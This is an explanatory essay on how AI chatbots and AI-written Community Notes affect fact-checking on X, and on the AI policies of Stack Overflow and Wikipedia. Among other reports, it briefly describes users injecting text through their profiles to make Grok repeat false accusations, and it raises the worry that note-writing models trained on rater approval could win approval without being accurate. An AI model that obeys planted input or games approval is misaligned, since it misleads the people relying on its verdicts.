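In June 2025, during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport got more than 6.8 million views on X. The user who posted it insisted it showed real damage in Tel Aviv and challenged people to ask Grok. When he asked Grok himself, its answer contradicted him, but others kept asking. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) compared the 312 answers they got.

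Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's answers accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The share was 34% including answers that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. Some answers said a sign in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

A chatbot can contradict itself like this because it chooses among likely tokens partly at random, and because a small change in the question or the search results can lead to a different answer. Each user who tagged Grok saw one answer and probably didn't know how much the others varied. The variation also helps anyone who wants a particular answer, because they can keep asking until they get it. If each answer has a 34% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a person who asks five times has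 an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to quote.

Looking at many answers together would have helped in this case, since Grok did not accept the video in most of them. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) introduces a public tracker that similarly shows the median of Grok's replies about each widely questioned post. Mantzarlis thinks Grok may be right more often than not across many posts, but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about breaking news. The article mentions Grok's false claims about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran.

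The airport video was one case from a larger study. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. A language model classified nearly 130,000 of them as about the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification. The researchers did not check all 130,000 for accuracy, so the study gives no overall error rate. Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, consistently stating in more than 170 answers that it could not verify the claim.

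Access to the news contributed to Grok's error about another fake video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok found accurate reports of Iranian strikes from CNN and other outlets and treated them as evidence that the video was real. The reports showed that such a scene was possible but contained no information about where the video came from.

### When the operator changes the chatbot

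In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics, such as the television company HBO. There is no evidence that white South Africans face genocide. According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said it had investigated thoroughly.

This failure differed from the one with the airport video, where Grok's answers varied at random and asking it again had some value. In May, something had changed in the chatbot itself. An operator can change a chatbot's behavior by retraining the model or by editing the standing instructions it receives with each question, and either change can affect everyone who uses it. Asking again doesn't help if every answer comes from the same altered system, and taking the median of a thousand answers would only give a more precise estimate of the altered view.

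It also makes it harder to know how much to trust Grok. A person who had checked a hundred of its answers in April and found them reliable would have had good reason to trust it, but that record no longer applied in May. The change was easy to notice because the replies were so far off topic. If an operator had changed Grok's answers only on questions about South Africa, many users would probably have missed it. A newspaper's owner can also change what the paper prints, but usually has to work through editors and reporters who may object or resign.

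Grok has since gone through a phase of calling itself a mechanised Hitler and later praised Musk as a greater genius than Isaac Newton, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Users can also interfere with individual answers. In August 2026, some got Grok to repeat false accusations against Musk by putting provocative claims in their own profiles. Grok's account attributed this to "prompt injection", in which a model treats text that someone has planted in its input as an instruction. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) also covered the incident. The incident seems to have been a prank, but someone could use the same weakness to make Grok give a false verdict in a serious argument.

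### Giving the model better evidence

Grok began citing the Community Note on the airport video within about a minute of its appearance. Its answers were much more accurate once it had this human fact-check to draw on. It cited the note 67 times in answers that called the video fake, although a few answers still called the footage real.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each claim.

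The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For each label, precision is the share of the claims given that label that deserved it, and recall is the share of the claims deserving it that received it. The two combine as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is a model's average F1 score over the six labels, and a perfect model would score 1. Guessing at random among six equally common labels would give about 0.17. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that the models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 without outside help. Using six labels makes the models look worse than a plain true-or-false question would, because confusing "True" with "Mostly True" counts as an error. Letting models reason at length before answering added only 0.06 on average.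 Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find useful pages.

The researchers then supplied the models with the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles, and the best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. This shows that a model can find the right fact-check and report it correctly when PolitiFact's staff have already worked out the answer. It is much weaker evidence of how a model would handle a claim that nobody has checked yet, and people on X often ask about posts that are only a few hours old. In Glauser's article, the misinformation researcher Cameron Martel similarly expects AI to be useful against familiar myths but unreliable on events that are still unfolding.

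Publishing a fact-check doesn't guarantee that Grok will use it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing articles about them. Even after publication, Grok accepted as real an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. It also denied that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini made errors as well. Full Fact's list, from August 2026, contains only mistakes, so it can't show how often Grok is wrong.

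There is still no good error rate for the version of Grok that people were using at the end of 2026. Renault and colleagues' requests date from 2025, and Wack and Warren's from the start of 2026. xAI released a new base model, Grok 4.5, in July 2026 (Sizov 2026, *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, a Ukrainian report on an unrelated Grok fault). The new model may well be more accurate, but these studies can't show by how much.

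## AI-written Community Notes that human raters approve

Grok's answers can appear in a thread without anyone's approval. In Community Notes, a language model can propose a correction, but X displays it under the post only if human raters approve it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this division of work, and X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. By June 2026, AI was writing more than half of the displayed notes. People who believe such a note without checking it are deferring to the raters as well as the model, so it matters how reliable the raters' approval is.

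### From a doubtful post to a visible note

Users who doubt a post can request a note or ask Grok whether the post is true, and X usually chooses posts for AI writers based on these requests and questions. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at X, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Members of the public can build an AI writer, but it must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. The checks test whether the links work, whether the notes are abusive and whether they address the post's claim without adding opinions.

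After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its recent notes that raters approved minus the share they rejected. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

X's own program, the Community Writer, is by far the largest. It first estimates whether a note on a post is likely to win approval. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X, and each either drafts a note or declines. Other models screen the drafts, and one of them compares the post's images with screenshots of the cited sources. Smaller operators have their own safeguards. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a bot the journalist runs, which cites only web addresses returned by a real search because an earlier version hallucinated.

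At first, only Community Notes contributors can see a proposed note, which carries a label if AI wrote it. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses these ratings to approve it, reject it or leave it waiting for more ratings. Approval takes at least about ten ratings, and most notes are never approved or rejected. The Community Writer can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it seems likely to fail.

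In a newer variant, contributors can also suggest changes to a model's draft. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), the model keeps revising a rejected draft and resubmitting it for rating until it has stable approval or two weeks have passed.

### Why both sides have to agree

The algorithm converts the three possible ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. It then explains each rating as a sum of four terms, as *Community Notes by X* describes:

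rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. It isn't given their political leanings, but Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the inferred viewpoints align closely with politics. A note's score is the part of its popularity that its raters' generosity and viewpoints don't explain. X generally displays a note if its score is above 0.4.

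Suppose two notes each receive 90 helpful ratings and 10 unhelpful ones. On the one-sided note, all the helpful ratings come from left-leaning raters and all the unhelpful ones from right-leaning raters. On the other, 45 of the 50 raters on each side find the note helpful. For simplicity, assume the first two terms add up to 0.4 for every rater, and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right.

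| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Slant | Score | Displayed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided note | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Note both sides liked | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For the one-sided note, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Its 90% approval adds little to its score because the raters' viewpoints explain nearly all of it. The real algorithm estimates all the terms together and lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

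Under a simple majority vote, the side with more active raters could publish corrections of its opponents and block corrections of itself. Requiring both sides to agree prevents this, but it also lets either side block an accurate note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings and found that a small fraction of bad raters could suppress helpful notes.

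### Seven months of AI-written notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by Spence Purnell for the American think tank R Street, compares 31,464 notes by 24 AI writers with about 392,000 human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Purnell uses the results to argue against European-style regulation of content moderation.

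Those percentages count a note that is still waiting for ratings as a failure. Purnell therefore also calculated a verdict success rate:

verdict success rate = approved notes / (approved notes + rejected notes)

Among notes that reached a verdict, human raters approved 88.8% of those written by AI and 68.5% of those written by people. Counting only these notes avoids penalising writers for a shortage of raters, but it leaves out about four-fifths of the AI notes and an even larger share of the human ones. Some of the excluded notes had plenty of ratings but support from only one side. Another 7,040 AI notes had too few ratings, and R Street projects that they would yield about 6,200 more visible corrections if people rated them. That is probably optimistic, because it assumes that neglected notes are as good as the ones that attracted raters.

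AI notes received 304 ratings for every note that X displayed, compared with 908 for human notes. These totals include ratings on notes that X never displayed. The AI total was lower because AI notes were about twice as likely to be displayed and received fewer ratings each, about 55 on average compared with 81. The median time from writing a note to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI and 6.3 hours for people, which was not a significant difference.

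Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note. They gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings for AI notes and 42.4% of those for human notes. One AI note accurately stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location.

The difference in display rates is partly due to what each group writes. AI writers can only submit notes that call a post misleading, whereas 17.6% of the human notes defended the post. X doesn't display notes that defend a post, and excluding them would raise the human display rate to at most 11%. AI writers also work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post.

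### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker dealt with the difference in posts by running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and comparing its notes with human notes on the same posts. Grok 4 Fast gathered evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The system wrote no note for about 36% of the posts it retrieved. It submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those posts.

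In this comparison, X displayed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. The human rate was twice the one in R Street's data, which suggests that much of the AI writers' lead there came from which posts they worked on.

The AI writer was at a disadvantage, however. It had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

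Li and Bakker therefore also analysed the 108,169 individual ratings. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1, after adjustment for differences between individual raters and notes. For right-leaning raters, the difference was only about 0.01. They then recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, but the shares that would have qualified for display did not differ significantly. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

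Raters liked the AI notes slightly better than the human ones. They were more likely to praise the AI notes' sources (58% against 51%) and less likely to complain of bias. They called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones, but unnecessary more often (37% against 26%). The AI writer did best on subjects with established sources, such as health, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

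### Are people leaving?

The share of visible notes written by AI has grown quickly. Indicator, a publication that follows Community Notes, put it at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026. Indicator traced 50.3% of the notes displayed in early May 2026 to only eight AI writers. In June, X's Community Writer alone wrote 52%.

Human participation may have started falling before there were any AI writers. In *From Notes to Bots* (2026), Zhou and Hou studied the effect of Grok's launch in X's threads in March 2025. According to Indicator, they used the three months before the launch to project how participation would have continued without Grok, then compared this projection with the three months after it. The method attributes any shortfall to Grok. Zhou and Hou found significant declines in note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings.

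This assumes that nothing else pushed participation off its earlier trend. The projection would already include a steady decline that began before March, but not a sudden disruption. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level when notes temporarily disappeared from X in May 2025. Unless an analysis excludes that outage, the drop looks like an effect of Grok. The news also changes how many posts need correcting, and the months before Grok's launch included a US presidential inauguration.

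Slower problems may also have worsened. By late 2024 X had opened the programme worldwide, so it could no longer grow by adding countries. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, which may have discouraged writers. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing newcomers whose first note had just passed or just missed the threshold for publication. Publication raised the chance of a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error included zero.

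Fewer requests don't necessarily mean fewer notes either. *Request a Note* (2025) found that contributors typically wrote a note before a post had received the five requests needed to alert them. Bobek and colleagues also found little overlap between Grok's use and Community Notes. Wack and Warren report that 84.4% of the posts people asked Grok about had no note, displayed or not. Most of those posts might not have received one even without Grok, but people may also have decided not to write one because Grok had answered. Since September 2025, questions to Grok have also helped supply AI writers with posts, so these questions may now lead to some notes as well as replace others.

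It is also unclear whether AI writers are displacing human ones. R Street found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived, and they describe AI notes as an addition to human work. But if the Community Writer's share was still 52% in September, people wrote at most 89 of the displayed notes that month for every 100 they wrote before AI writers arrived. This estimate is rough because it combines a June share with a September total.

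In June, 42% of posts with a visible note had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors were satisfied with the AI note. It could equally mean that contributors had stopped competing with a program that is usually faster.

If Community Notes loses writers, it could eventually lose raters too. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that new contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdicts. Someone who no longer expects to write notes has less reason to rate them, and the system depends on human ratings to control the AI writers. R Street suggests reducing the backlog by adding AI raters, whose ratings would count less than people's. That might speed up decisions, but models would then be helping to approve other models' work.

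### Does approval mean that a note is accurate?

Raters do stop some false notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was then in his second term. Raters didn't approve it, or another AI note that wrongly dated a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston to 2017. But screenshots of that second note spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

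The scoring rule measures whether people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, and it doesn't test accuracy separately. This often favours accurate notes, because a false correction of one side's post gives that side a reason to look for the error. People have less reason to look for errors about things neither side cares about, such as the source of a viral animal video. Raters may also avoid difficult checks. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research showing that claims that take more effort to investigate are less likely to receive ratings.

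The best evidence that notes are accurate comes from a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. But people wrote those notes before X allowed AI to write them, and good sources on vaccines are easy to find.

A person who writes a neutral note with good sources has usually done some research. X trains one Grok model on what raters have found helpful and another to predict which notes they will approve. These models could learn to produce the tone and sourcing that raters like without getting the facts right more often. The checks on sources should reduce this risk, but Miller and colleagues evaluate the Community Writer mainly by approval, speed and the number of ratings it uses. Approval may therefore become weaker evidence of accuracy as the models get better at producing notes that raters approve.

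For now, the display of an AI note is a fairly good sign that both sides accept it, but a much less reliable sign that it is true. R Street's 88.8% is an approval rate, and the share of those notes that were accurate could be higher or lower. Experts could estimate that share by checking a random sample of displayed AI notes, as the medical professionals did for COVID-19.

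## Stack Overflow's ban on generated answers

In December 2022, volunteers at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT within days of the chatbot's release on 30 November. They could not keep up with screening out the bad ones. Community Notes relies on volunteers for a similar job, because it lets AI write corrections and has volunteers turn down the bad ones.

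Stack Overflow is the largest of the 173 question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network. Users vote on answers, and authors earn reputation points that gradually unlock moderation tools. Users also elect a few unpaid moderators. Much of an answer's value comes later, when someone with the same problem finds it through a search engine. *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that after ChatGPT's release, many newcomers posted its answers with very little checking to collect points quickly.

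### Cheap to write, slow to check

ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* quotes the moderators' reasons for the ban. They said ChatGPT's answers were usually wrong but looked right, and anyone could produce them. People who could not or would not check the answers were posting thousands of them. Spotting a bad one often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject, and the work had "effectively swamped" the volunteers. Under the ban, moderators could punish a user for posting a ChatGPT answer even if the post would otherwise have been acceptable.

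Punishing people for acceptable posts follows from the time it takes to check answers, though it looks harsh. Suppose generating an answer takes one minute and checking it takes an expert ten. Someone who pastes answers for an hour then creates ten hours of checking, and somebody has to do all of it if moderators may remove an answer only after finding a mistake. When moderators may remove an answer because a chatbot wrote it, they only have to recognise where it came from, which is usually quicker. They will also delete some correct answers and some that people wrote themselves.

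Stack Overflow had always received bad answers, but they took some time to write and often looked careless. With ChatGPT, people who didn't understand a question could quickly post a bad answer that looked careful.

### How often ChatGPT was wrong

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared each reply with the accepted human answer, documentation and tutorials, and found errors in 52% of the replies. The standard was strict, since a single misused term made an answer incorrect. For questions posted after ChatGPT's release, which are closer to what moderators were dealing with, the figure was 58%.

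The most common problem was that ChatGPT misunderstood the question. One person asked why the file-upload area on a web page wasn't working. ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and finding the file on the computer, when the fix was to add an identifier to the upload field. Mistakes in the code were also hard to spot at a glance, because only 2% were syntax errors. Most were faulty logic or calls to the wrong functions, some of which did not exist.

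The study can't show that ChatGPT was less accurate than the people it would have replaced. Kabir and colleagues judged ChatGPT's answers partly against accepted human answers, so they did not measure how often ordinary human answers were wrong.

The study also tested whether readers notice ChatGPT's errors. Twelve programmers, all but one of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones without being told which was which. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. Participants could run the code and search the web, except for Stack Overflow, yet they missed the errors in 39% of the wrong answers. They spent about four minutes on each pair of answers, so someone skimming for a quick fix would probably miss more.

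Seven of the twelve participants said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Participants correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, so mistaking its answers for a person's was not the main problem.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the 56 comparisons, and 77% of those answers were wrong. This is weak evidence that they were drawn to the errors, because 63% of the questions had a wrong ChatGPT answer to begin with. With only about 20 preferences, the gap between 63% and 77% could easily be chance.

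### The strike of 2023

In late May 2023, the company that runs the network told moderators to stop removing posts just because they seemed generated. According to Wu and colleagues, it sent moderators private instructions on 29 May and published a conflicting version the next day. *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a summary for users of another site in the network, explains that both versions had the same practical effect. The company now allowed generated posts on every site if they met the usual standards. Moderators could still remove a generated answer if it was bad, but someone once again had to check it first.

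The company believed that moderators were suspending innocent people. AI-text detectors wrongly flag some human writing, and the company argued that people writing in a second language suffered most. Because the site saves drafts as people type, the company could also estimate how many answers were pasted in as large blocks. That number jumped after ChatGPT's release but had returned to its old level by about May 2023, while suspensions stayed high.

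This was a reasonable worry, but the figures don't settle it. Once people could be suspended for pasting generated text, they had a reason to retype it or paste it in pieces, which the company's measure would miss. Moderators replied that they relied mainly on their own reading of the posts, not on detectors.

On 5 June, moderators and other users went on strike. Moderators stopped handling reported posts, and volunteers switched off a spam-catching program. In IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), the moderators call the strike a "last resort" against bots overrunning the site.

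The strikers had other grievances besides AI. Wu and colleagues read 2,070 messages about the strike and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many were still angry that the company had removed a well-known moderator without warning in 2019. One former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have led to a strike in 2015. Strikers also objected that the company had stopped releasing free public copies of the sites' content, which volunteers used to build offline versions for places such as prisons and Antarctica.

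Negotiators reached an agreement on 2 August. Stack Exchange withdrew the May policy and apologised to moderators who felt it had accused them of racism. Under the interim rules, moderators could again act against generated posts, but if staff asked, they had to point to one strong sign or several weak ones that a post was generated. The company ruled out some signs. It also agreed to warn people who paste text into the answer box. The trade site DevClass reports that the company changed how it communicates with moderators and set up a process for cases where it seems to have broken its agreement with them.

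The list of accepted signs that an answer was generated is secret at the moderators' request, because publishing it would show people how to avoid detection. Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping platform governmentality*, conclude that these confidential signs helped restore discipline as a way of governing the site. The secrecy makes sense, but it prevents outsiders from testing how often the signs implicate innocent users. The strike restored the moderators' powers but did not resolve the company's original question about such users.

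The ban on Stack Overflow was still in place after the settlement, when the company began testing a tool called Answer Assistant on other sites in the network, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. The tool writes answers with AI but hides them until users have verified and edited them. At first, only sites whose moderators agreed took part, and they could limit the tool to, for example, old unanswered questions. As with Community Notes, people approve the text before the public sees it. Unlike in 2022, the volunteers can decide how much checking to take on.

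### Did the ban improve the answers?

Borwankar and colleagues tried to measure the ban's effects in *Unraveling the Impact*, published in the journal *Information Systems Research*. They compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a section of Reddit outside the ban's reach, using a method called difference in differences:

estimated effect = change on Stack Overflow − change on AskProgramming

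For instance, if the average answer grew by 15 words on Stack Overflow and by 5 words on Reddit, the estimated effect would be 10 words. Subtracting Reddit's change removes the influence of anything that affects both sites equally.

After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than those on Reddit, and they received more upvotes. The style of questions did not discernibly change. But users posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people seemed to be contributing for the first time. Borwankar and colleagues interpret the changes in the answers as compensation, with people working harder to show what they know when they can't use AI.

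The ban came within days of ChatGPT's launch, so any comparison of the months before and after the ban also includes the effects of the launch. Comparing Stack Overflow with Reddit removes those effects only if the launch affected both sites equally, which is doubtful. A chatbot can often supply the specific fix that a Stack Overflow user wants, while people may also go to Reddit for conversation. Wu and colleagues cite research by Burtch and others that attributes falling activity on Stack Overflow, particularly among new users, to generative AI itself. The ban may therefore have had little to do with the drop in newcomers.

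The same departures could have changed the answers. If people take their easy questions to a chatbot, the remaining questions will tend to need longer and more complex answers, even if the people answering don't try any harder. Deleting generated posts also directly reduces the number of answers and can raise the average upvotes per answer if the deleted posts were unpopular.

Some of the change in style may have come from answers written by ChatGPT. Kabir and colleagues found that its answers were about 25% longer than human ones and more often positive in tone (85% against 73%). Any generated answers that moderators missed after ChatGPT's launch would therefore have made the average answer longer and more positive, which is what Borwankar and colleagues observed. Generated answers would have had the same effect on Reddit, but Reddit may have attracted fewer of them.

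The higher upvotes are weak evidence that the answers were more accurate, because they show only that readers liked the answers, and Kabir's participants sometimes liked wrong ones. Wu and colleagues also cite a study by Li and Kim that found large declines in the number and quality of Stack Overflow answers, especially among heavy users. That study was about generative AI in general rather than the ban, but it is a reason to doubt that the higher upvotes meant the site was improving.

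Borwankar and colleagues ran two further checks, one of which used Italy's temporary nationwide ban on ChatGPT in 2023. That ban came months after the chatbot's launch, so it avoids the problem of timing. They report that this check supports their findings. But Italy restricted access to the chatbot, while Stack Overflow only restricted where people could post its text. Losing access gave people in Italy a new reason to ask other programmers for help, whereas Stack Overflow users elsewhere could keep asking ChatGPT and stop using the site.

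The other check was an experiment in which 440 people responded to a scenario. When the scenario restricted AI-generated content, people did more to signal their own knowledge. This is the best evidence for the compensation theory, because the researchers set the rule themselves and ChatGPT's launch could not affect the result. It does not show how much people compensate on the real site, or whether their answers are more often correct.

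The company's May 2023 policy might have provided a cleaner test because it weakened the ban six months after ChatGPT's launch, but the strike began less than a week later and disrupted everything else on the site. Comparing sites in the network that adopted their own bans at different times would be more promising.

### Fewer questions and fewer experts

Activity has since fallen far more than the ban could plausibly explain. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), a Chinese report based on the network's public data, counts 1,304 new questions in July 2026, down more than 99% from 207,000 in March 2014. A ban on generated posts gives people little reason to stop asking their own questions, but they have good reason to stop when a chatbot can answer at once.

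Huxiu also blames the site's strict moderation, which began turning newcomers away long before ChatGPT. Nearly half of new users' questions were closed or downvoted. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community replies that people now reach the site's knowledge in other ways, and that those who predict the site's death mistake this for the knowledge disappearing.

The people who could check answers are leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Kenny Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Experts might lose interest for a reason some of Wu's interviewees gave, which is that they had contributed partly for recognition and AI companies were using their answers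 without crediting them.

### Which reasons survive better models

The moderators' claim that ChatGPT was usually wrong was about the models of 2022. In 2023, Kabir and colleagues found that the newer GPT-4 correctly answered 6 of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. If that rate held for the whole sample, GPT-4 would have failed on at least 37% of the questions, though 21 is too few for a reliable estimate. Models in 2026 are much better at programming, so these figures don't show how often they make mistakes.

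Better accuracy changes the cost of checking in two ways. If *c* is the time it takes to check one answer and *p* is the share of answers that are right, then:

checking time per right answer = *c* / *p*

checking time per wrong answer found = *c* / (1 − *p*)

If each check took ten minutes and 48% of answers were right, as with GPT-3.5, experts would spend about 21 minutes for each right answer they approved, so they might as well write the answer from scratch. At 95% accuracy, they would spend less than 11 minutes, so generated answers could save them time. But they would find a wrong answer only once every 200 minutes, instead of every 19. Few volunteers would keep checking at that rate, and the remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot.

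A site doesn't have to check every answer. Stack Overflow never did this with human answers, and instead relied on readers to vote and comment after publication. If generated answers became more reliable than typical human ones, a ban could make the site less accurate. This is the strongest argument for lifting the ban. Its supporters would then need a reason other than error rates to keep it.

One such reason is that a pasted answer adds little if the person asking could have got it from a chatbot, unless the poster has tested it or knows enough to choose it over the alternatives. This argument was weaker in December 2022, when many people had never used ChatGPT, but it now applies to almost everyone who asks a question online. A poster who doesn't understand the answer also can't help when someone replies that it fails on their computer.

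Reviewers' time is still scarce in 2026, at least in some programming projects. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) explains new rules for contributors to the main code of the Rust programming language. Nelson complains that polished work no longer indicates effort or understanding, that easier coding adds to an existing shortage of reviewers, and that people waste others' time by copying messages to and from a model. These complaints would apply even if the code were usually correct. Nelson also mentions uses that respected the community, such as translating messages into English.

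Checking answers could also become easier. A programmer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, and a model can write tests for it. This helps less with questions such as how to organise a large program, where a bad decision may cause trouble only years later.

A ban can also keep useful answers off the site, a drawback that moderators had little reason to consider in 2022. When someone solves a problem in a private chat, nobody else can find the solution, correct it or vote on it. A generated answer that an expert has tested and posted publicly would help the next person more than no answer. Stack Overflow now gets about 42 new questions a day, so it might manage to check all generated answers to them, if enough experts remain. It would still need to limit answers to its more than 24 million old questions, since a single user with a chatbot could otherwise flood the site again.

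## Wikipedia's rules for articles and for discussion

A true statement belongs in a Wikipedia article only if readers can check it in a reliable published source, whereas a generated answer on Stack Overflow is useful if it works, no matter what wrote it. Anyone who adds a claim to Wikipedia that others are likely to challenge has to cite a reliable published source for it. Editors don't take each other's word for facts, even when one of them is an expert. If a historian describes a medieval siege from memory, Wikipedians call that original research, and others may remove the description even if it is accurate.

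A chatbot's answer therefore has no standing as evidence. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a list of rules kept by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, includes a guideline against citing AI output as a source. Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the rules but isn't itself binding, makes one exception, for text that a reliable outlet has published and checked for accuracy. Readers can't look up a chatbot's private reply to an editor the way they can look up a cited book, so this objection applies however often chatbots are right.

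Wikipedia's sourcing rules alone don't justify a ban on chatbot-written articles, because generated text can also cite published sources. English Wikipedia's editors adopted such a ban in March 2026, after trying narrower rules.

### From speedy deletion to a ban

Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, editors let administrators delete some AI-generated pages immediately, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) quotes the three signs that justified this: a remark meant for the chatbot's user, references that didn't exist, and nonsensical citations. Any of these suggested that nobody had read the page before posting it.

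Most bad generated articles probably show none of these signs. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, ran an AI-text detector called Pangram on 3,078 new articles that its participants had written since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, and about half the staff spent a month checking them, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. They expected invented references but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that a cited source was real and looked relevant but did not contain the claim. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

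This is the best evidence for banning generated text that cites sources, although Wiki Education gives no comparable figure for the articles that Pangram didn't flag. Newcomers who write for themselves also misread sources, but few of them are likely to get nearly every citation wrong.

On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a short guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using language models to write new articles from scratch. It did not cover adding generated paragraphs to existing articles, and *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors saw it as a placeholder. The replacement, accepted on 20 March 2026, prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite any article text. More than 40 editors discussed it, and they overwhelmingly supported it. In 2023, the community had considered a ban too harsh. The workload seems to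 have changed its view, since 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors.

The ban has two exceptions. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as they review the changes and the model adds no content. A separate guideline lets them use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

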